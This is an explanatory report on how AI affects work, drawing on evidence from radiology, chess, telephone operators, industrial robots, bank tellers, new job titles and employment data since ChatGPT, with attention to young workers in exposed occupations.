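| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial was designed to show that screening with AI support was not much worse than screening without it, and it did. The difference in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance. With AI support, radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

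In this trial, AI displaced radiologists from much of the second reading and complemented the remaining readers by helping them find more cancers. The trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist was still necessary. It compared two ways of organizing the work, whereas Agarwal and colleagues compared the same radiologists with and without an AI prediction. That difference may be why AI helped in this trial but not in their study.

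### Radiology since 2016

Radiology is also the best-known case of a failed prediction about AI and jobs. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, saying it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* notes that he was largely right about the technology. US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging.

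Hinton was wrong about the demand for radiologists. Their number in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, according to the American College of Radiology. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, an economist puts the growth over the past decade at about 10%. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job openings, and about a fifth had been open for more than 60 days. Some hospitals and imaging centers have backlogs of more than a month. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about analyzing images, and that radiologists would work with AI.

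Radiologists kept their jobs partly because reading scans is only one of their tasks. They also advise other doctors, and some perform procedures. Another reason is that AI has handled a narrower range of questions than its test scores suggest. The economist Gans cites analysis showing that AI does well on questions with plenty of clean data, but that these are a minority. Someone also has to choose which AI to use and know what to look for.

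Demand for scans grew too. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made imaging cheaper and faster. But the population is also aging, and more Americans have health insurance.

The shortage of radiologists is weak evidence that AI complements them, because it has other causes. The share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2% before the pandemic and 2.5% in 2022. Training a new radiologist takes five or six years after medical school. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that there are about as many radiologists per person as fifteen years ago, even though the population is older and needs more scans. Pay could have risen for these reasons even if AI had slightly reduced the need for radiologists.

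Radiology shows that a profession can grow for ten years after AI begins to match its members at one of their main tasks. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if AI could do all of a radiologist's tasks, which nobody has yet observed.

### Chess teams and research experiments

In 2005, chess computers calculated well but were weaker at long-term planning, so a person could still add something. That year, in an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers, two American amateurs with three computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Garry Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with computers mattered more than having the strongest player or machine.

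Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually picks a worse move. In top-level correspondence chess, where players can spend days checking a move with a program, nearly every game now ends in a draw. This progression resembles the low-overlap case in the model by Amin and colleagues, in which people and AI working together do best at first, but AI later does better alone.

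Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it may be a poor guide to decisions that depend on experience and taste. Choosing research experiments seems closer to what people usually mean by judgment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 experts eight open-ended AI research problems, with at least two experts attempting each problem. The experts and models described the experiments they wanted, and the same AI coding agent ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip.

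The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, so it would typically need less than half as much computing time to reach the same result. With so few problems, the true advantage could be from 1.15 to 4.4 times. The model cost about one-thirtieth as much as the experts. The leading models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

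The experts chose experiments without AI help, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't show whether an expert could have improved on Opus 5.5's choices. The problems also had quick, measurable results, and someone else had already decided they were worth solving. In the terms used for the radiologist, the AI was better at predicting which experiment would help, but it didn't have to judge which research mattered.

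Evidence about that kind of judgment is thinner. *rTaste* (2026) cites studies in which AI judges matched experts' preferences among research ideas only partly, or little better than chance. But experts can be wrong about which ideas will succeed, so an AI that disagrees with them isn't necessarily a worse judge.

### Roles reserved for people

People can keep a decision role even when AI decides better, if the law requires a person to fill it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in the United States, the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. This protects radiologists, since even a more accurate AI can't take over the final reading until the rule changes.

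The rule reserves the role for people but doesn't set how many are needed. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues took 2.8 minutes per patient. If a physician could approve an AI's reading in 30 seconds, one physician could cover more than five times as many patients. Unless the number of scans grew as much, hospitals would need fewer physicians for this work while still obeying the law.

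Liability gives employers another reason to keep people in some roles. It is still unclear who would be responsible if an AI working alone missed a cancer, so a hospital has reason to keep a doctor who can answer for the result. But if the AI's developer agreed to pay for the system's mistakes, and its insurer found that the system made fewer of them than doctors did, paying a doctor to sign off could become an unnecessary expense. A company can compensate a patient, but it can't lose a medical license or go to prison. The desire for someone to face personal consequences is a more lasting reason to keep a human in a role, and it may apply to judges and military commanders.

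Trust in human decision-makers can protect a role even when no law reserves it for people. A defendant may accept a sentence from a judge more readily than from a machine. Some of this trust rests on the belief that people make better decisions, and it could fade as AI builds a record of fewer mistakes. Where patients mainly want a person to explain the decision and support them, as in Imas's relational sector, that person doesn't have to make the decision.

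### Approval without understanding

A person who has the final say may in practice approve whatever the AI recommends. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read for blood clots in the lungs as one American hospital system introduced an AI tool. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. The number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patients' death rates stayed about the same.

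The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. The data are consistent with both explanations. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags and others accepted almost all of them, so they probably contributed very different amounts to the decision even though they held the same formal role.

A supervisor who rejects more of an AI's recommendations isn't necessarily more useful. Suppose an AI gets 100 out of 10,000 cases wrong. A supervisor catches half of these mistakes but also wrongly overrules the AI in 1% of the cases it got right. The supervisor prevents 50 mistakes and causes 99, so the total rises from 100 to 149. To reduce the total, the supervisor would have to wrongly overrule the AI in fewer than about one in 200 of the correct cases. This gets harder as the AI becomes more accurate.

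Someone who approves an AI's recommendations without understanding them still has a job and may still be answerable for mistakes. But to have a real role in the decision, they must be able to recognize a bad recommendation and have the time and authority to reject it. An employer can test this by including some cases with known errors and measuring how many the person catches, as well as how many correct recommendations they reject. Measuring how often they agree with the AI isn't enough, because a careful supervisor of a very good AI would also agree almost every time.

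The role of approving decisions can also become a formality without anyone deciding that it should. People who rarely work through cases themselves get less practice at spotting errors, and employers who see them approve nearly everything have reason to give them less time for each case. If this happened in many organizations at once, people could gradually lose influence over institutions they still officially run.

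## Evidence from earlier automation

Most people who want a job still find one, despite centuries of worry that machines would leave them without work. But automation can affect an occupation differently from the people working in it when the machines arrive, or from the workforce as a whole. Economists have measured a few cases closely enough to separate these effects.

### Telephone operators

In 1920, operators connected most American telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 4% of young, white, American-born working women did this job, mostly for AT&T, the country's largest employer. AT&T then began to install mechanical switches, which connected a local call when the caller turned a dial. Smaller cities usually changed over all at once.

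*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that had changed to dial telephone service by 1940 with more than 2,500 that hadn't. The timing was partly due to chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939.

After the change, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. For local calls, this was close to competitive exclusion. Operators still handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies, which took more training and experience.

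Feigenbaum and Gross tracked the women who lost these jobs using family trees from a genealogy website, which let them follow women who had married and changed their names. Ten years later, operators from cities that had changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those from other cities. Operators who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Those who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

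Women who reached working age after the change did better, and their employment rate stayed about the same as in cities without dial service. Among working women aged 16 to 25, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in secretarial work by 0.5. Most of the added secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries in that city before, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in this period. These shifts fit the prediction that people move toward work that machines do less well, although the youngest women moved mainly into restaurant jobs, which paid less.

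Telephone rates usually went up when a city switched to dial service, so cheaper calls don't explain the new jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross think other employers found uses for the workers AT&T no longer hired.

The result for later cohorts is uncertain. At the usual 95% confidence level, the data can't rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs, or a change in wages of up to 10% either way. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, employment did fall after the change.

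### Industrial robots

Industrial robots are programmable machines that weld, paint or package without an operator. According to MIT Sloan, their number in the United States quadrupled between 1993 and 2007, to about one per thousand workers.

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the advances in robotics in each industry. An area with many car plants counted as highly exposed, whatever later happened to its jobs, so the study is a fairly good test of the prediction that workers lose most where machines can do much of the same work. Employment and wages fell in the more exposed areas relative to the others, although the two groups had followed similar trends before 1990.

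In an early version of the study, summarized in NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), each additional robot was associated with a loss of 5.6 jobs in its area. The estimated national loss was smaller, partly because areas trade with each other and customers elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods. In an article for VoxEU, Acemoglu and Restrepo put the national loss as low as three jobs per robot. With one robot per thousand workers, that is about 0.3% of jobs. The national figure depends on their model because comparing areas can't detect effects they all share.

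European researchers have reported better results for workers, partly because many of them studied individual firms. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021) found that Spanish manufacturers added jobs after adopting robots, while competitors without robots lost jobs. Job growth at the firms that adopted robots therefore doesn't show that robots helped workers across the industry.

In Germany, Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that new service jobs made up for the manufacturing jobs lost to robots across whole local labor markets. Workers already in the plants mostly stayed, often with new tasks, but young people found fewer openings. This is the reverse of what happened among telephone operators, where existing workers lost out and newcomers adapted, so stable total employment can hide losses for either group.

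### Bank tellers

People who expect AI to create as much work as it destroys often cite bank tellers. The economist James Bessen made the case with this example in 2015. According to his figures, reported in Econlife (2015), the number of cash machines in the United States grew from 60,000 to 352,000 between 1985 and 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000.

Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Bessen found that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, but that the number of urban branches grew by 43%. Urban branches therefore employed about 93% as many tellers in 2004 as in 1988 (13/20 × 1.43), so the new branches made up for most of the cut. Governments had also relaxed limits on where banks could open branches, which contributed to the growth. The number of US tellers rose between 1985 and 2002, but total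 US employment grew by about a quarter, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce.

Bank teller employment stayed broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, according to Fortune (2026). It has since fallen by nearly 30%, to a little over 340,000, and job postings have dropped by almost two-thirds. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* attributes the decline to digital banking, mobile apps and automation. Cash machines took over some of tellers' tasks but also made branches cheaper to run, which created work for other tellers. Banking apps let customers avoid branches altogether, so lower branch costs no longer protect teller jobs.

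The decline was slow to appear in the number of bank branches. Brookings noted that the United States had slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007, even though customers could already deposit checks by phone. As with farm horses in 1940, decades of coexistence with the new technology were poor evidence that the niche would last.

An industry can also grow while one of its occupations shrinks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported a forecast that the number of tellers would fall by 12% between 2021 and 2031 while financial occupations as a whole grew by 7%. These figures don't show what happened to individual tellers, some of whom probably moved to better jobs in the same bank.

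### New job titles since 1940

The best evidence that people find new niches comes from the US Census Bureau's index of roughly 30,000 job titles. The Bureau adds a title when enough people report it on their census forms. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares successive editions of the index to find the additions, which include airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970 and sommelier in 2010. It estimates that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles added since 1940.

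This figure is approximate because the public data don't show how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if 5% of an occupation's titles were new, 5% of its workers had new jobs. They later gained access to what people had written on survey forms and found that 18% of workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970, according to MIT. The 18% can't be compared directly with the earlier figure because the two cover different periods. Many new titles are specialties within old occupations, such as an electrician who installs solar panels.

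Autor and colleagues studied where new job titles come from by comparing the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers did, such as an automatic mail-processing machine in the case of mail handlers. They counted it as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produced, such as a method of strengthening fingernails in the case of nail technicians. Occupations with more augmentation gained more new titles, while automation had no clear effect on the number.

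The two kinds of patent also had opposite effects on employment. Autor and colleagues tested whether the relationship was causal by using differences in patenting that resulted from breakthroughs about 20 years earlier.

| Effect on an occupation's employment, per decade | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more exposure to augmentation | +0.5% | +0.3% |
| 10% more exposure to automation | −0.3% (could be chance) | −0.5% |

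The balance seems to have shifted against workers after 1980, though Autor and colleagues consider their measures too rough to be sure.

The kind of new work changed too. Before 1980, much of it was middle-wage work in factories and offices. Since then, college graduates have mostly found new work in well-paid professions, while people without degrees have mostly found it in low-paid personal and health services. A follow-up paper, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), found that people in new work tend to be younger and better educated than other workers. New kinds of jobs may therefore do little to help older workers whose jobs have disappeared.

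New work also pays more than similar existing work, but this advantage fades as more people learn the skill. This supports the prediction that pay rises for scarce human work that technology makes necessary, and the warning that newcomers then bring that pay down.

### Whether the precedent applies to AI agents

The argument from precedent is that machines have always destroyed some work, people have always found other work, and AI will be no different. Autor and colleagues write in the follow-up that the usual theory behind this argument "is not as ironclad as it may appear." Machines could in principle keep taking over tasks until workers received almost none of the economy's income. They think this hasn't happened because new work keeps creating a need for scarce human expertise.

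In the past, new work went to people largely because existing machines couldn't do it. A telephone switch could not type a letter or serve lunch, so young women who would have become operators could do that work instead. An AI agent that answers a company's phone calls may also be able to take notes, write letters and learn office tasks that nobody has invented yet.

The share of work left to people depends on how long they keep each new task before machines take it over. Suppose that new tasks amounting to 1% of all work appear each year, and that machines take over each task after 40 years. People then do the tasks introduced in the past 40 years, or 40% of all work. If agents instead learn each new task after two years, people are left with 2%, even though new work appears as fast as before. Keeping the human share at 40% would require new work to appear 20 times as fast. The example assumes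 that agents eventually learn every task, so any work they can't do or aren't allowed to do would add to the human share.

Data on job titles can't show whether machines are starting to take on new tasks, because the Census Bureau lists only work that people do. Email created the task of filtering out spam, but software soon did nearly all of it, and "spam filterer" never became a common occupation. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that automation may create new tasks for machines, which they can't measure.

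Employers' incentive to create new work could also change. After cities switched to dial telephones, employers seem to have created secretarial jobs partly because capable young women had become easier to hire. If AI agents become abundant and cheap, employers will have the same reason to create tasks for them.

Demand, as well as machines' limitations, created new human work. Autor and colleagues found that new job titles appeared faster in occupations where demand grew as the population's age profile changed, including practical nursing and housekeeping, and more slowly in those that faced competition from Chinese imports. MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* reports that government-backed research and manufacturing during the Second World War also created much new work. More spending on care or scientific research could create new work again, but this would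 help workers mainly where customers want a person or where agents do the work badly.

Regulation can reserve new work for humans as long as the law lasts. If dentistry develops another specialty and the law requires a licensed dentist to practice it, an AI agent can't take it over just by learning how to do it.

Slow adoption gave people time to adjust. Inventors developed mechanical telephone switching in the 1880s, but AT&T started using it only in the late 1910s and finished converting its network in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) asked why automating a single function took nearly a century. In a 2023 draft of the same study, they explain that operators' work was tied to almost everything else AT&T did, so the company had to reorganize much of its business. Companies that adopt AI agents may face similar delays, even though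 they don't have to replace switching equipment.

But the operators' experience suggests that a slow national transition does little for people already in the job, because the change came all at once in each smaller city. Newcomers to the workforce in those cities coped with the same sudden change, apparently because other employers nearby were hiring and the operators' jobs had made up only about 2% of the jobs young women held. AI agents could affect many occupations in the same city at the same time. In that case, the places worst hit by the Depression may be the better guide, because employment did fall there and young women had few other employers to turn to.

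## Employment since generative AI

Many telephone operators lost their jobs when dial telephones were introduced, while young women who started work later mostly found other jobs. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the pattern in the United States has looked more like the reverse, with layoffs staying low but fewer young people getting into occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

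### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, the largest US payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares workers of different ages.

They found no sign of economy-wide displacement. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable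 gap.

Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that one in five young workers lost a job. A graduate who becomes a home health aide instead of a programmer widens the gap by making the exposed group one person smaller and the other group one person larger. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, although employment grew in every older age group.

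Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. A dashboard that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates with ADP data shows that employment has fallen sharply among young software developers and customer service representatives but grown among older ones. Among home health aides, whose work overlaps little with AI, the youngest group has grown fastest.

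Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined whether employment varies with how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models as automation, where the user hands over a task, or augmentation, where the user works on it with the AI. Using the first such data, from March 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where automation was one standard deviation more common. With data from later releases, up to April 2026, the difference is 8 points.

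The evidence that augmentation benefits employment is weaker. Among the youngest workers, augmentation has no clear relationship with employment in either dataset. Among those aged 41 to 49, one standard deviation more augmentation is associated with about 2 points more employment growth in both. Augmentation seems to be associated with more work for experienced people, but nobody has shown that it creates openings for beginners. The classification also covers only one company's users, and Claude does the classifying.

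### Other explanations for the gap

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and expensive credit makes employers hire less. Job postings in occupations exposed to AI also started to fall that year before the release, as Brookings notes in a review of the research. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI.

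In the August revision, employment of young workers grew 18 points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed, and accounting for interest rates didn't change this figure. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is a better argument against interest rates as the cause.

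The researchers conceded more on timing. When they controlled for changes that affected a whole firm, the decline among exposed young workers became statistically significant only in 2024, and they accept that other causes were at least partly behind the earlier decline. A 2024 start also makes more sense if AI is responsible, since few employers could have reorganized their hiring within weeks of ChatGPT's release. These firm-level estimates later proved sensitive to how the researchers processed the data, though they still point in the same direction.

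Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. Relative to the least exposed group, young workers' employment in the most exposed group rose by about 13 points until mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. The other 17 points of decline came later, so the end of the boom does not explain them.

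Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Employers might be hiring fewer recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, for example if the pandemic left them less well prepared. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the 18-point difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which could be due to chance. But AI is especially good at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. Problems specific to graduates also wouldn't explain why exposed occupations that employ few graduates lost young workers.

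The payroll figures may also overstate the national change. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey whose estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The decline in young people's office jobs therefore looks real, whatever its cause, but a 19% shortfall probably doesn't apply to the whole economy.

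### Firms that adopt AI

If AI is the cause, employers that use it should be changing their hiring more than those that don't. The ADP data can't be used to test this because they don't identify the firms. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. It counts companies as adopters if they advertised jobs that involve using generative AI, and compares their foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies. A parent company's decision to adopt AI is less likely to reflect business conditions in a country where it only has a subsidiary, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of AI.

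The junior share of the adopters' workforce fell, mainly because senior employment grew. If an office of 40 juniors and 60 seniors hires another 10 seniors, its junior share falls from 40% to 36% without the loss of any junior jobs. Total employment seems to have grown modestly. This result is much milder than the absolute decline in the American payroll data, even though Chandar worked on both studies. It suggests that AI makes experienced workers more valuable, while beginners gain little and may not lose much. The method misses companies that use AI without mentioning it in advertisements, and affiliates of multinationals may not behave like small local firms.

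The effect is sharper in programming. According to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), adopting the coding assistant GitHub Copilot cut firms' quarterly hiring of junior software engineers by roughly 40% and left hiring of experienced ones unchanged. Firms also posted fewer technical jobs, but each posting stayed up as long as before, which suggests that they wanted fewer people rather than that they were filling vacancies faster. Experiments usually find that AI speeds up beginners the most, yet these firms hired fewer of them, perhaps because an experienced engineer with AI can now do the simple work that used to go to a beginner.

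Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) found the opposite in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, which linked 21,559 US firms' spending on AI to their workforce records. Over the two years after adoption, firms that spent heavily grew their headcount by about 10% and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Firms that spent little had no significant change.

Kharazian reports in *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (2026) that adopters were already larger and growing faster than other firms, and more likely to have venture capital. A startup that has just raised $20 million will probably buy AI tools and hire people, and it would have hired many of them without the tools. Heavy adopters at first spent an average of only about $34 per employee per month, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*, so early spending on AI may mostly be a sign that a firm is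 ambitious. Headcount started to grow only 6 to 12 months after adoption. This delay is some evidence of a real effect, since firms may first have to learn to use AI, but it could also be the time startups need to recruit.

Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, which sells companies the cards and software they use to pay for things such as AI, so Ramp benefits if companies conclude that spending on AI helps them grow. Simon works for Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data. Even if spending on AI does help companies grow, the adopters may be taking customers and workers from other firms, as Spanish manufacturers with robots did.

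### National figures

In October 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. It also wasn't clear that changes in the mix of occupations had followed AI's arrival.

This doesn't contradict the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 held about 7% of the jobs in the ADP sample in 2022, and a little over half of those jobs, or about 4% of all jobs, were in the two most exposed groups. A gap of 21 points in that 4% is less than 1% of total employment. Ordinary hiring and firing could easily hide a change of that size, even though it would matter a great deal to the young people affected.

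New graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Also counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking didn't change these results.

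Unemployment rates may understate AI's effect on graduates, because those who can't get the job they trained for often take another one. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by how exposed their college majors are to AI. Among those with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors.

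The most complete records come from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys about AI chatbots to government data on earnings and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had encouraged or introduced chatbots, and many workers had new AI-related tasks. But earnings and hours hadn't changed for either workers or workplaces, and the data are precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release.

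That is strong evidence that early chatbots didn't displace many Danish workers, but it provides little evidence about agents because the two years ended in late 2024. That is about when the American decline starts to stand out once the researchers control for other changes at each firm. Total hours would also change little at a workplace that hired one senior employee instead of one junior.

In a survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), 78% of American firms used AI, but executives reported little effect so far on productivity or employment. They expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25% and reduce headcount by 1.2% over three years. They may have based these forecasts on the AI they had at the time, which was much less capable than the agents released later in 2026.

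AI is also not yet widely used for most tasks. In surveys described in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), 45% of US workers used AI for their jobs in May 2026. But for more than 97% of tasks, most of the people who do the task did not use AI for it. Exposure scores can also differ greatly from actual use. They predict that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 17% do, partly because they handle sensitive records. Studies that rely on these scores count such jobs as exposed, which makes any effect of AI harder to detect.

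### Slow hiring or competitive exclusion

Young people could be losing ground because AI does the entry-level work they used to do, or because employers are hiring fewer people overall. Since 2023 the United States has had a low-hire, low-fire labor market, in which firms keep their employees but add few new ones. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) explains that this hurts young people most because new entrants to the workforce depend on openings, while people who already have jobs are fairly safe.

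A drop in hiring looks the same in employment data whatever causes it. Suppose employers in an occupation hire 100 people aged 22 every year and keep them until they turn 26. The occupation then has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. If employers cut hiring to 80 a year, that number falls to 320 after four years, a 20% drop with no dismissals. The drop would be the same whether employers hired fewer people because they were worried about the economy or because AI was doing the work.

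A general slowdown could also produce a larger decline in exposed occupations. Many of these jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, while a warehouse worker may have started at 18. A hiring freeze would therefore hit exposed occupations in the same age group that the payroll study examines. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. This makes it less convincing that a general slowdown explains the whole gap, but it doesn't show how much of the rest is due to AI.

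Unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds rose by 3.5 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025. The St. Louis Fed attributes 2.9 points to the general shortage of openings and 1.1 points to growing demand for AI skills, with other factors slightly reducing unemployment, as reported by Fast Company Middle East. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes about 45% of the decline in employment to AI.

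These shares are rough estimates. The researchers measured AI by counting job postings that ask for AI skills, which shows what employers want from applicants but not whether AI has replaced anyone. If AI has made some employers stop advertising jobs, the model counts that as a general shortage of openings. The model also implies that the decline of manufacturing raised the employment rate of recent graduates by 2.2 points, which is hard to believe.

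Young people without degrees are much less likely than graduates to work in exposed occupations, yet their unemployment has also risen over the past three years, as EPI's *Class of 2026* points out. EPI, a think tank that focuses on workers, concludes that AI is probably not driving the weak labor market. The rise among non-graduates is good evidence that something besides AI is weakening the job market, but a general slowdown could be hurting all young people while AI makes things worse for some.

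Ecologists test for stable coexistence by checking whether a species recovers after becoming rare, and a similar test may soon be possible in the labor market. *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) reported growing evidence in September 2026 that the US labor market was recovering. If slow hiring was the main problem, young people should return to programming and customer service as hiring picks up. If overall hiring rises but employers still don't hire beginners in exposed jobs, exclusion becomes the better explanation. The August payroll study ends in June, which is too early to show which explanation is right.

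### Call centers and freelancers

Call centers are a good place to look for displacement, because AI can now handle many calls and chats from start to finish. Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

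In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the people who leave call centers for another job move to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. These jobs also consist largely of talking to customers and handling information, so they overlap with what AI can do nearly as much as call center work does.

The Philippines, one of the world's largest call center countries, has so far been an exception. Its industry association says contact centers and related outsourcing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). The association has a reason to sound optimistic, and its figure includes office work other than calls. But the growth may be real. If companies in rich countries automate the simple calls and send the difficult ones to cheaper workers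 abroad, call centers could shrink in those countries while they grow in the Philippines. Filipino workers' jobs would then be safe only until AI can handle the difficult calls more cheaply.

Freelancers felt the effects sooner because clients hire them by the project and can cut back without dismissing anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research on one platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writers had 2% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less per month. Other research it cites found that demand for writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.

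Spending clearly shifted to work that AI complements, but the writers didn't necessarily move into that work. Few people can go from writing product descriptions to training machine learning models within a few months. Most studies of freelance platforms count jobs and earnings on the platform, so they don't track people who leave it.

### The labor share

American employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on track to be the first in which their share is below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Models by Restrepo and others predict a falling share if AI takes over a growing part of production.

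Many things besides AI could also lower the labor share. It had been falling, with interruptions, for decades before generative AI, and economists have blamed globalization, weaker unions and the rise of very large companies. The figure leaves out what self-employed people earn, so it also falls when employees start their own businesses. The payroll data suggest that AI has so far affected less than 1% of jobs, too few for lost employment to explain a large fall in the share.

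The record low means that owners of capital receive a larger share of the economy's income than before. If AI later displaces workers on a large scale, they will depend more on public benefits or on owning capital. But workers' share can fall without making them poorer if the economy is growing, and the US economy was growing at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter.

### How the four predictions have done

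Under the ecological comparison, workers should lose most where AI can do much of their work and is also much cheaper. The evidence supports the first condition, since young people fared worse in exposed occupations, especially where users hand whole tasks to AI. No study here measured how much cheaper AI was than the workers, so the role of cost is untested.

Employment hasn't fallen for experienced workers in the same exposed occupations, which is a problem for this prediction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people learn from books and complements what they learn on the job, so older workers overlap with it less. In their data, experienced workers did better in occupations that depend on practical knowledge, even after accounting for education. But the link between book knowledge and young workers' losses disappears after the same adjustment. The explanation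 is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing who had done well, a habit Hardin warned about in ecologists.

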